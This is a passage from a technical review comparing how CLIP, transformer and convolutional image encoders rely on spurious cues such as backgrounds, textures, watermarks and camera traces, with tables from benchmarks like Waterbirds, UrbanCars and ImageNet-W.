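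The DFNDR-2B models are nearly identical to the MobileCLIP2 family, which averaged 80.1%. The CommonCrawl-2.5B models are CLIP transformers, and the larger ones lower their average. The base-size model with 16-pixel patches scored 70.8%, 8 points below the DFNDR-2B average, while a much larger one scored 26.8%. DFNDR-2B also combines filtering with "dataset reinforcement", which adds training information produced by other models. DFN-2B, which comes from the same line of work but lacks that step, averaged 62.8%. The label "unfiltered" for CommonCrawl-2.5B is also uncertain, because the MetaCLIP project filtered the 2.5 billion pairs it took from Common Crawl.

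The DataComp project designed a comparison to test filtering. Models trained on its filtered DataComp-1B and those trained on its unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although the models trained on filtered data scored 28 points higher on CelebA and 23 points higher on ImageNet. These averages also mix architectures, so they don't prove that filtering fails to reduce reliance on the UrbanCars cues.

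The patch-size table gives better evidence that data matter. The three base-size models with 16-pixel patches and 400 million training pairs score from 51.2% to 71.2%. That difference is too large to be due to chance in a test with 125 images per group, though the prompts may suit some models better than others. The model trained on MetaCLIP's data scored highest and the one trained on OpenAI's data scored lowest, even though MetaCLIP's data were meant to imitate OpenAI's.

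### ViT, ResNet and ConvNeXt encoders

Averages by type of image encoder favour ConvNeXt, but Sarridis and colleagues made no matched comparison between the types.

| Image encoder | Models | ImageNet | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 16 | 54.1% | 55.1% | 50.8% |
| ViT (CLIP family) | 85 | 62.0% | 71.0% | 53.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 12 | 74.1% | 83.7% | 61.9% |

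Training data could explain most of this order. OpenAI trained several of the ResNets on its own 400 million pairs, and models trained on those pairs average 48.7% on UrbanCars. The ConvNeXts mostly use LAION data, and models trained on LAION-2B average 62.2%. The ViT average includes models trained on very small datasets. ConvNeXt and ResNet are both convolutional, yet they differ more from each other than ResNet does from ViT, so the table doesn't support a general advantage for convolution or self-attention. Fang and colleagues cite a similar result from Radford and colleagues, who found that neither architecture nor size affected the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models.

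### Why data could help where size does not

A simple calculation shows how more data could reduce errors even if the correlations in the data stay the same. Suppose a model adds up independent evidence for "truck" against "sedan":

log-odds = e_car + e_background + e_object.

If 90% of trucks but only 10% of sedans appear in country scenes, a country background adds log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, to the log-odds of a truck, and an urban one subtracts 2.2. Suppose the co-occurring object is equally informative. If a model is 95% sure of a truck from the vehicle alone, e_car is about 3. The model still classifies the truck correctly with one misleading cue, which lowers the total to 0.8, but not with two, which lower it to −1.4. The ResNet-50 trained on UrbanCars shows this pattern, losing about 10 points of accuracy when either cue is misleading and 61 when both are.

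More photographs from the same source would leave the 90% unchanged but supply more exceptions. A thousand photographs of trucks would include 100 in urban scenes, and a million would include 100,000. These exceptions could help the model get better at recognising the vehicle itself. If e_car rose to 6, even two misleading cues would not change the answer.

Filtering the pretraining data could directly weaken spurious cues. When a photograph of an empty country road has a caption that mentions a truck, the model learns to associate the road with trucks. Removing such pairs weakens that association. But a filter that uses CLIP to score how well images match their captions could also favour trucks in typical scenes, which would strengthen it. Some correlations exist across the web and persist even in very large datasets. For example, Li and colleagues found watermarks on many photographs of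 cartons in LAION, as in ImageNet.

There is no such reason to expect a larger network to ignore the cues. It may recognise the vehicle better, which raises e_car, but it may also recognise a small cow that a smaller network would miss, so that e_object has its full effect. Contrastive training encourages both improvements. Sarridis and colleagues likewise suggest that larger models get better at exploiting context. This would explain why size helps less when the object is misleading, but correlations between models can't confirm it. UrbanCars would allow a direct test because its images are composites. *Inference Dynamics* describes versions with the object removed and the scene behind it intact, so researchers could measure how much the cow changes the answers of small and large CLIP models.

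## Linear classifiers and fine-tuning on pretrained features

A spurious feature, such as a stretch of water, changes a model's answer only if the final layer gives it enough weight. A network's features may therefore represent an object well even when the network misclassifies it. Researchers can distinguish poor features from poor weighting by replacing only the final layer. On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the failures come from the weighting. This complicates comparisons between model families, because some studies train a new linear layer, some fine-tune the whole network and some use text prompts.

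### What the features contain

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds. In three versions, the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of training images. In another, every bird was on a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same birds against grey.

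| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On grey backgrounds, the accuracies of all four networks are within 2 points of each other, including the one trained without any exceptions to the correlation. The correlation hardly changed how well the networks recognised birds, even though it greatly changed how much the background affected their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's class scores for a Waterbirds image were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The additive calculation for trucks and sedans is therefore a reasonable approximation, at least for this dataset.

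The network trained on grey backgrounds can't have learned the correlation from Waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as that of the network trained at 95%. Scenery missing from training can evidently cause errors too, so low worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network learned the correlation in its training set.

### Why a linear probe uses the background

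With good bird features available, a linear probe could ignore the background. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why it often doesn't. When a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, logistic regression with a very small penalty on its weights approaches the max-margin classifier. For labels y_i of 1 or −1, this is the solution to

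minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i w·φ(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training image i.

A feature with large values needs only a small weight to reach the required score. If the features are uncorrelated, the cost ‖w‖² equals

Σ_k v_k² / λ_k,

where λ_k is the variance of feature k and v_k is its weight times its standard deviation. High-variance features are therefore cheap to use, whether or not they belong to the object.

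An example loosely based on their simulation has 1,000 training images. The core feature equals the label, and the spurious feature is five times as large but has the wrong sign in 100 images. Each image also has its own peculiarity, such as an oddly shaped branch, represented by a feature that is 20 in that image and zero in all others. A classifier can use these extra features to memorise the 100 images where the spurious feature has the wrong sign.

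| Classifier | Core weight | Spurious weight | Weight on each exception's peculiarity | Cost | Score on a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 (right) |
| Spurious only | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.04 | −1 (wrong) |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0 (undecided) |

All three classify every training image correctly, and the mixed classifier's weights have half the squared norm of those of the classifier that uses only the core feature. But new exceptions don't share the memorised peculiarities, so the mixed classifier's core and spurious contributions cancel out on them. If both features had the same scale, the smallest-norm classifier that memorises only the exceptions would have a core weight of 0.67 and a spurious weight of 0.33, and it would classify new exceptions correctly.

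Whitening equalises the scales more thoroughly by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. It needs no background labels. When Holstege and colleagues whitened the features of a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds, the probe's worst-group accuracy rose by 13.5 points. Standardisation, which rescales each feature but leaves the correlations between them, lowered worst-group accuracy by about 10 points.

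Whitening helps only if the spurious features have high variance, and it doesn't stop a probe from memorising exceptions. It can make memorisation easier by enlarging directions that contain only noise, so Holstege and colleagues use a corrected estimate of the variances. On a text dataset in which negation words are the spurious feature, whitening brought no significant gain.

### Retraining the last layer

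Balanced data deal with the problem more directly. Kirichenko and colleagues call their procedure Deep Feature Reweighting:

1. Train the whole network on the biased training set in the standard way.
2. Discard the last layer and compute the features of the validation images.
3. Keep all validation images from the smallest group and a random sample of equal size from each other group.
4. Train a logistic regression on these features, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero.
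5. Repeat the sampling and training ten times and average the resulting weights.

The table compares the result with standard training and with group DRO, which trains the whole network and gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
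|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Retraining one layer raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by 4 points on both, because the new layer relies less on a cue that usually predicts the correct label. The comparison with standard training slightly favors retraining, since the retrained layer learns from validation images with known groups. Group DRO needs group labels for the training set as well.

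The method also works on ImageNet-9. With a new last layer trained on ordinary images, an ImageNet ResNet-50 correctly classified about 92% of objects on black backgrounds but only 86% of those on random ones. Adding training images with random backgrounds improved both figures, with little loss of accuracy on the original photographs.

Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet on images of a car or truck below a handwritten zero or one. When each digit always appeared with the same vehicle, the network relied entirely on the digit, and a new last layer couldn't reliably tell the vehicles apart. A new last layer could do so if just 1% of the training images broke this pattern. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) derives a similar failure for a two-layer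 convolutional network, which learns the spurious feature quickly while its response to the core feature barely changes. Networks pretrained on ImageNet are less prone to this problem on Waterbirds because they have already learned to recognise many birds.

### Architecture, pretraining and feature quality

If a last layer trained on balanced data performs poorly, the features probably lack information about the object. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used this reasoning in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* to compare features across 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, and 40 each on satellite images and chest X-rays.

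They first compared training methods. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% after standard training and 90.6% after group DRO. Once they retrained the last layer of both models, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. Group DRO had apparently improved how the last layer weighted the features, not the features themselves. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights throughout the network, gave a similar result on CelebA. Of the settings compared, training without it gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the last layer was retrained and the highest afterwards.

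On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining rose roughly in line with an architecture's average accuracy before it. Izmailov and colleagues found no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks. A large ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then trained on ImageNet-1k reached 88.9% on Waterbirds with standard fine-tuning, close to the 89.3% that Ghosal and colleagues reported for ViT-B/16. The ConvNeXt reached 97.2% with its last layer retrained.

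Pretraining mattered a great deal. With the architecture fixed at ResNet-50, random starting weights gave poor results on Waterbirds and the satellite images. Pretraining with ImageNet labels worked best, but DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn without labels, came close. SimCLR's low foreground sensitivity on RIVAL10 is therefore poor evidence that it fails to learn about objects. The linear heads in that test were trained on ordinary images, where the background still helped predict the class.

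For most models, fine-tuning on Waterbirds improved the features only slightly. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a last layer trained on balanced data, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. For a large ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. Many of the Waterbirds species are classes in ImageNet-21k, so Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. On the other datasets, fine-tuning improved the features of every model.

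Worst-group accuracy after fine-tuning depends on both the quality of the features and how the last layer weights them, and Izmailov and colleagues' results suggest that the weighting often accounts for more of the difference between models. The advantage that Ghosal and colleagues found for transformers after ImageNet-21k pretraining may therefore come partly from the weighting. However, Izmailov and colleagues' evidence is a trend across many models, not a comparison of matched pairs like Swin and ConvNeXt. Retraining the last layers of those pairs on balanced images would show how much of Swin's lead remains.

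### CLIP from zero-shot to full supervision

Radford and colleagues also replaced the text prompts of their best CLIP model with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled images. The table gives the accuracy of both versions on ImageNet and five shifted test sets. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. The zero-shot ObjectNet figure is lower than the 72.3% in their main comparison because the prompts here use ImageNet's class names.

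| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear classifier | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 84.2% | −4.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0% | 66.2% | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 75.3% | −1.9 |

Average accuracy on the five shifted sets fell by only 1.5 points. Effective robustness fell much further, mostly because a model with 85% accuracy on ImageNet would be expected to do considerably better on shifted images than one with 76%, and that improvement did not occur.

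Radford and colleagues trained classifiers on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 images per class, and effective robustness shrank gradually as ImageNet accuracy rose. With 16 images per class, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. With the full training set, its robustness advantage over ordinary ImageNet models had mostly disappeared.

One explanation is that the new classifier uses correlations specific to ImageNet. Radford and colleagues raised this possibility but said they had no confident answer. These test sets don't isolate spurious features, so they can't show whether the explanation is right. *Spuriosity Rankings* supports it more directly, since CLIP's effective robustness also fell in that paper's tests after the same change.

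### Averaging zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple way to recover much of the lost robustness. They fine-tune CLIP as usual, then average each weight with its original value:

θ = (1 − α)θ_0 + αθ_1,

where θ_0 are the zero-shot weights, θ_1 the fine-tuned ones, and α is a number between 0 and 1. They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the images the model will meet.

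If only the linear classifier has changed, averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores. This halves any extra weight that training put on the background, but also any extra weight it put on the object. This equivalence doesn't hold when the whole network is fine-tuned, and averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives useless results. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the line between their weights.

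Weight averaging raised accuracy on the five shifted sets by 4 to 6 points over earlier fine-tuning methods, and ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.6 points. It also beat the zero-shot model on the shifted sets by 1 to 9 points. On six other shifts, including satellite images from new periods and video frames, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points, and accuracy on the original task fell by at most 0.3 points.

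In the same experiments, the results of ordinary fine-tuning depended heavily on its settings. A higher learning rate could raise accuracy on the target dataset while sharply lowering it on shifted images, and the best settings couldn't be identified from target accuracy alone. Averaging improved results on these test sets, so it could plausibly protect a CLIP model fine-tuned on a dataset like Waterbirds, but the experiments don't establish that.

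### DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2

Newer encoders have strong features for recognising species. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a linear probe on its encoder, which was trained on unlabelled images, reaches 89.8% accuracy on iNaturalist 2021, a large dataset of plant and animal species. The best model trained with image-text pairs reached 87.0%. If the pattern Izmailov and colleagues found also holds for DINOv3, a last layer trained on balanced data should do well on Waterbirds when using its features. These accuracies don't show how a probe trained on biased images would perform.

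Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) mention in passing, in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, that DINOv2, a ViT and the first SigLIP didn't seem to pick up the correlation between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds. They wanted to measure how well sparse autoencoders separate the two in these encoders' features. They trained one probe on the biased Waterbirds images and another on balanced images. They then removed the components most associated with the background, retrained the first probe, and calculated how much of its accuracy gap to the second it had closed. They dropped this score because the encoders' apparent lack of reliance on the correlation made it too noisy to use.

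This is an observation, not a test of robustness. Dhimoila and colleagues give no accuracies for these probes, overall or by group, and offer no explanation. The observation would fit the idea that a probe gains little from using the background when the bird features are strong, but errors in the smallest group could also go unnoticed in an average over all the birds.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests methods for reducing reliance on the background. With a CLIP ConvNeXt, it reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds for Automatic Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer on held-out images and gives more weight to those the original model performs poorly on. The paper's own method did better, and its accuracy was almost the same when the training set had no birds on atypical backgrounds. On vehicle photographs, the paper's results with SigLIP 2 were consistent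 with those for CLIP. These results suggest that bird and background remain separable in CLIP's features, but they don't show which encoders rely most on backgrounds when these methods aren't used.

### Which comparisons between families are fair

Each procedure adds something of its own to the result:

| Procedure | Example | Influences besides the pretrained features |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | CLIP on CounterAnimal | Prompts and text encoder |
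| Linear layer, ordinary images | All models on RIVAL10 | Correlations in those images, scale of the features |
| Linear layer, balanced images | Last-layer retraining | Choice and number of balanced images |
| Fine-tuning on biased images | ViT and BiT on Waterbirds | Learning rate, length of training, augmentation, number of exceptions |

Fine-tuning affects results even within one architecture. ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s fine-tuned on Waterbirds in the standard way had worst-group accuracies of 60.0% in Sagawa et al., 68.8% in Izmailov et al. and 74.9% in Kirichenko et al. This 15-point spread is wider than Swin's largest lead over ConvNeXt, so worst-group accuracies from different papers can't be used to rank model families. Comparing families within one paper is safer only if both had suitable fine-tuning settings.

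Zero-shot CLIP's worst-group accuracy of 70.1% falls in the same range, but the ResNets had trained on Waterbirds and CLIP hadn't. Zero-shot CLIP was also competitive with classifiers trained on ImageNet labels on Salient ImageNet-1M. These comparisons are fair for choosing between complete systems to use as they are, but they can't show which image encoder has better features.

RIVAL10 gives a fairer comparison of the encoders because every model had a linear layer trained for the same ten classes. But Holstege and colleagues' analysis implies that an encoder can do badly with such a layer just because its background features have high variance. Training two linear layers per encoder, one on biased images and one on balanced images, would help show whether the encoder lacks usable object features. If it fails only with the biased layer, it has them, and if it fails with both, it probably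 doesn't. The same test would help with robust ResNets, whose larger accuracy gaps on Waterbirds were measured with linear probes trained on the biased images.

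## Texture, watermarks and camera traces

Model families rank differently when researchers test cues other than the background. Transformers and CLIP models lose less accuracy than a standard ResNet-50 when a watermark covers the image or its texture changes. But CLIP's features carry some of the clearest traces of the camera and of image compression, while encoders trained without labels generally carry the weakest. Training explains a good part of these differences. In one test of shape, the results of two ResNet-50s with different training differed much more than those of a ResNet-50 and a transformer.

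### The cue-conflict test

A network that recognises leopards only by their spots might call a leopard-print sofa a leopard. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues introduced the cue-conflict test to find out whether networks rely on shape or texture. They used neural style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images with the shape of one class and the texture of another. One image has the shape of a boat and the texture of a chair.

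The result is usually a single number:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of images the network assigns to the class of the shape, and N_texture the number it assigns to the class of the texture. Images that it assigns to any other class drop out. A network that labels 200 of 1,000 images by shape and 300 by texture has a shape bias of 0.4. So does one that labels 40 by shape and 60 by texture, although it gets neither class right in 90% of the images.

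Which network seems more like people can depend on which errors are compared. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) found that ViT had a higher shape bias than traditional convolutional networks, but that a ResNet was closer to people on the full distribution of errors.

People nearly always classify objects by shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a shape bias of 0.90 to 0.97 for people and 0.32 to 0.34 for its conventionally trained networks. Training that imitates the development of human vision raised shape bias from 0.32 to 0.73 with similar accuracy. Another setting reached 0.94, but accuracy generally fell as shape bias rose. Training can therefore close most of the gap in shape bias between conventional networks and people. These networks were trained on the ecoset dataset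 instead of ImageNet, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for ImageNet models.

Shape bias measures whether a network relies more on shape or texture, while RFS measures whether it is more sensitive to the foreground or the background. A network that recognises ships partly by the outline of a harbour uses both shape and background. The low RFS of robust ResNets therefore doesn't show whether they rely on shape or texture. Adversarial training could plausibly raise shape bias while lowering RFS, because small alterations can disturb fine patterns more easily than large outlines, and large outlines occur in backgrounds as well as in objects.

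### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion that many researchers drew from the cue-conflict test. They have three objections to its design:

- The "texture" also contains colours and pieces of outline from its class.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object. A convolutional network that averages over the whole image therefore receives more evidence for the texture's class.
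- People in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes of the classes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Their own test weakens one cue at a time and measures

relative accuracy = accuracy with the cue weakened / accuracy on the original images.

The researchers tested networks on 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 everyday categories. They also tested 20 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. To disturb the overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps most edges, and to remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

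| | Overall shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| ViT | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Swin | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
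| DeiT | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| CLIP ViT | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with much of the texture removed, but only 28% on images with local shapes broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

Comparing those two figures gives weaker evidence than it seems to, because the two changes differ in strength. By the researchers' own measurements, the bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid leaves less than a fifth of the shape, so shuffling would be expected to reduce accuracy more. A further experiment, which weakened two cues together, gives better support. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained, and very badly when only colour remained.

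A network can also prefer texture when the cues conflict and still classify ordinary photographs correctly without it. Suppose shape supplies 3 units of evidence for a class and texture supplies 5. In a cue-conflict image, the network chooses the texture's class, by 5 to 3. In an ordinary photograph, both cues support the same class, so removing the texture leaves 3 units for the right answer. But this can't explain why the basic ResNet-50 did so badly on shuffled images, which keep their texture. The objection about pieces of outline can explain it, because if much of what looked like texture in the cue-conflict images was local shape, shuffling would destroy it.

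The modern training recipe raised ResNet-50 from 0.28 to 0.62 on local shape, close to ViT's 0.64, with no change in architecture. EfficientNet scored only 0.24, so a newer convolutional design doesn't ensure a good result. Swin and DeiT did better than ConvNeXt, but they have about three times as many parameters. CLIP came closest to people, though its lead over DeiT on local shape is under 3 points, which could easily be chance with 800 photographs. Burgert and colleagues note that shuffling creates artificial edges and that some modern augmentations resemble shuffling. Training with those augmentations may have prepared networks for this test.

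Reliance on texture also depends on the kind of image. Weakening the texture substantially lowered the accuracy of the same ResNet-50 design when it was trained on satellite and aerial photographs. For most of the medical datasets, removing colour lowered accuracy more than weakening texture did.

### The carton watermark

Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. The carton photographs in the validation set have none. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 76% of all validation images but only 48% of the cartons, and heatmaps showed that it focused on the watermark in training images.

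Li and colleagues tested this cue by laying half-transparent Chinese characters over every validation image. They called the result ImageNet-W and measured how accuracy changed over all 1,000 classes and on the carton class alone. A rise in carton accuracy suggests that a model relies on the watermark, since the characters carry no information about the box. The table shows a selection of models. MAE is a training method in which a transformer learns to fill in hidden patches, and RegNet is a family of convolutional networks.

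| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Change over all classes, in points | Change on cartons, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.5% | −14.8 | +22 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v3, linear probe | 74.6% | −20.7 | +44 |
| RegNet | 80.8% | −14.1 | +32 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| MAE ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
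| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI data | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 72.7% | −4.9 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |

Across all classes, the transformers lost far less accuracy than ResNet-50. But on cartons, the two ViTs trained with labels gained almost as much as ResNet-50. The validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so the difference between +40 and +34 percentage points is three photographs.

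The watermark seems to lower accuracy over all classes partly through its link with cartons and partly because its characters make the picture underneath harder to recognise. In ResNet-50, it raised the average predicted probability of "carton" by 7.6 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 26.7 points. In OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, that probability hardly changed, but accuracy still fell by 4.4 points.

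Tests with other watermarks on ResNet-50 separate these two effects more clearly. The English word "shortcut" lowered overall accuracy by 6.4 points and raised carton accuracy by 8. Its Japanese equivalent lowered overall accuracy by only 2.7 points but raised carton accuracy by 18. Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters more than its wording, although the effect is much stronger when the characters look like those in the training photographs. The smaller drop in ViTs' overall accuracy is therefore better evidence that they tolerate an overlay than that they ignore the shortcut.

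Zero-shot CLIP relied less on the watermark by either measure. It still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, which Li and colleagues attribute to similar watermarks on carton photographs in its training data. This differs from reading misleading text, because the added characters mean "shortcut", not "carton". The comparison somewhat favours CLIP, because the cue comes from ImageNet.

### Three cues in the same models

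Li and colleagues also tested many of these models on texture with Stylized ImageNet, which changes the textures of ImageNet photographs by style transfer, and on background with the ImageNet-9 gap. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. SWAG models are pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images.

| Model | Watermark | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last layer retrained | 25.4 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
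| ViT-B/16 | 6.7 | 62.6 | 5.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 6.1 | 61.4 | 6.5 |
| MoCo-v3 ViT-B/16, linear probe | 16.0 | 63.4 | 7.8 |
| SWAG ViT-B/16, linear probe | 7.8 | 67.3 | 10.4 |
| SWAG ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 5.4 | 67.0 | 4.4 |
| MAE ViT-L/16, fine-tuned | 4.4 | 62.5 | 3.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot, OpenAI data | 4.5 | 61.3 | 3.7 |

The two ViTs trained with labels did better than ResNet-50 on the watermark and on texture, but no better on the background. CLIP was among the best on all three. This seems to conflict with its low scores in the noise tests, but is consistent with Hesse and colleagues' results with swapped backgrounds. The training method again mattered within one architecture. Fine-tuning SWAG instead of using a linear probe more than halved its background gap, but barely affected its loss on texture.

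All the models performed poorly on the stylised images. ResNet-50 classified about 7% of them correctly, and the transformers in the table classified between 13% and 23% correctly. Style transfer is a much harsher change than Burgert and colleagues' filter, and it can blur an object's outline as well as replace its texture. The large drops in accuracy therefore don't isolate each network's reliance on texture.

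Li and colleagues' main comparisons don't include adversarially trained networks, so they don't show whether robust ResNets' weakness on backgrounds extends to watermarks.

### Reducing one cue can strengthen another

A network that stops using one shortcut may start using another. Li and colleagues call this the Whac-A-Mole problem. It is clearest in UrbanCars because the background and an extra object each predict the type of car. The table gives the percentage-point change in a ResNet-50's accuracy when one or both cues are misleading.

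| Training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Group DRO nearly removed the effect of the cue it had labels for, but made the other cue two to three times as harmful. This makes sense because the network can still reduce its training error by using the unlabelled cue more. CutMix did the most damage on backgrounds, as it did with BiT on Waterbirds, but it halved ResNet-50's reliance on the carton watermark. A method's effect on one cue therefore does not reliably predict its effect on another.

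The order in which networks learn the cues makes the problem harder. After one pass through UrbanCars, a ResNet-50's answers matched the background in 83% of the validation images and the extra object in 61%. After the second pass, the background figure had fallen to 71% and the object figure had risen to about the same level. Some methods infer shortcut labels from the mistakes of a briefly trained network, so they find the background after one pass and the object after two. Using the labels from either pass reduced reliance on one cue and increased it on the other.

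The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Retraining the last layer with stylised images reduced the loss on changed textures from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but the carton gain rose from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three photographs. Many of the other increases that Li and colleagues report on ImageNet are also small. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that there is no theory of when reducing one shortcut strengthens another.

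Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each type of altered image, plus one for unaltered images. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new image resembles and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. The method reduced both UrbanCars gaps at the same time, but it requires researchers to know the types of shortcut in advance.

### Traces of cameras and compression

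Photographs also contain cues that people usually can't see. JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing, the camera and its settings all leave small patterns in the pixels. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in 47 frozen encoders. Some were trained with ImageNet labels, some on images alone (such as DINO and MoCo-v3), and some on images with text (such as CLIP and SigLIP).

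To test for processing traces, researchers altered ImageNet images in known ways, then trained a linear classifier to identify the alteration from each encoder's features. The alterations included six levels of compression and three each of sharpening and resizing. Image-text encoders could exceed 80% accuracy on all three tasks, compared with chance levels of 17%, 33% and 33%, respectively. Accuracy was highest for a ConvNeXt trained with text, and many ConvNeXts trained with labels also carried strong traces. Accuracy was generally lowest for encoders trained on images alone.

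To study camera traces, the researchers collected Flickr photographs with their technical data. A classifier could guess the camera from the subject if, for instance, people photograph birds with particular lenses. To limit this, the researchers covered the central 95% of each picture. Using features from the remaining border, a classifier identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every image-text encoder and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% by chance. The encoder families differed less on camera traces than on processing traces, and the self-supervised encoders did best on some camera settings.

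To test whether the traces affect an encoder's answers, Ramos and colleagues classified images by their nearest neighbours, the training images with the most similar features. In one version, training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and those of other classes had different compression. The second version reversed this. If the encoder ignored compression, accuracy would be the same in both. The difference in accuracy was largest for image-text encoders, followed by some label-trained models, mainly ConvNeXts, and smallest for self-supervised encoders.

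These conditions are extreme, because the compression of every training image depends on whether that image shares the test image's class. With compression assigned at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. Traces therefore matter mainly when they correlate with the classes.

In a test without artificial processing, the team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same object or scene among a set of candidates. One encoder succeeded nearly every time when the wrong candidates came from the other type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type as the given photograph. Image-text encoders again showed the largest differences.

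### Where the traces come from

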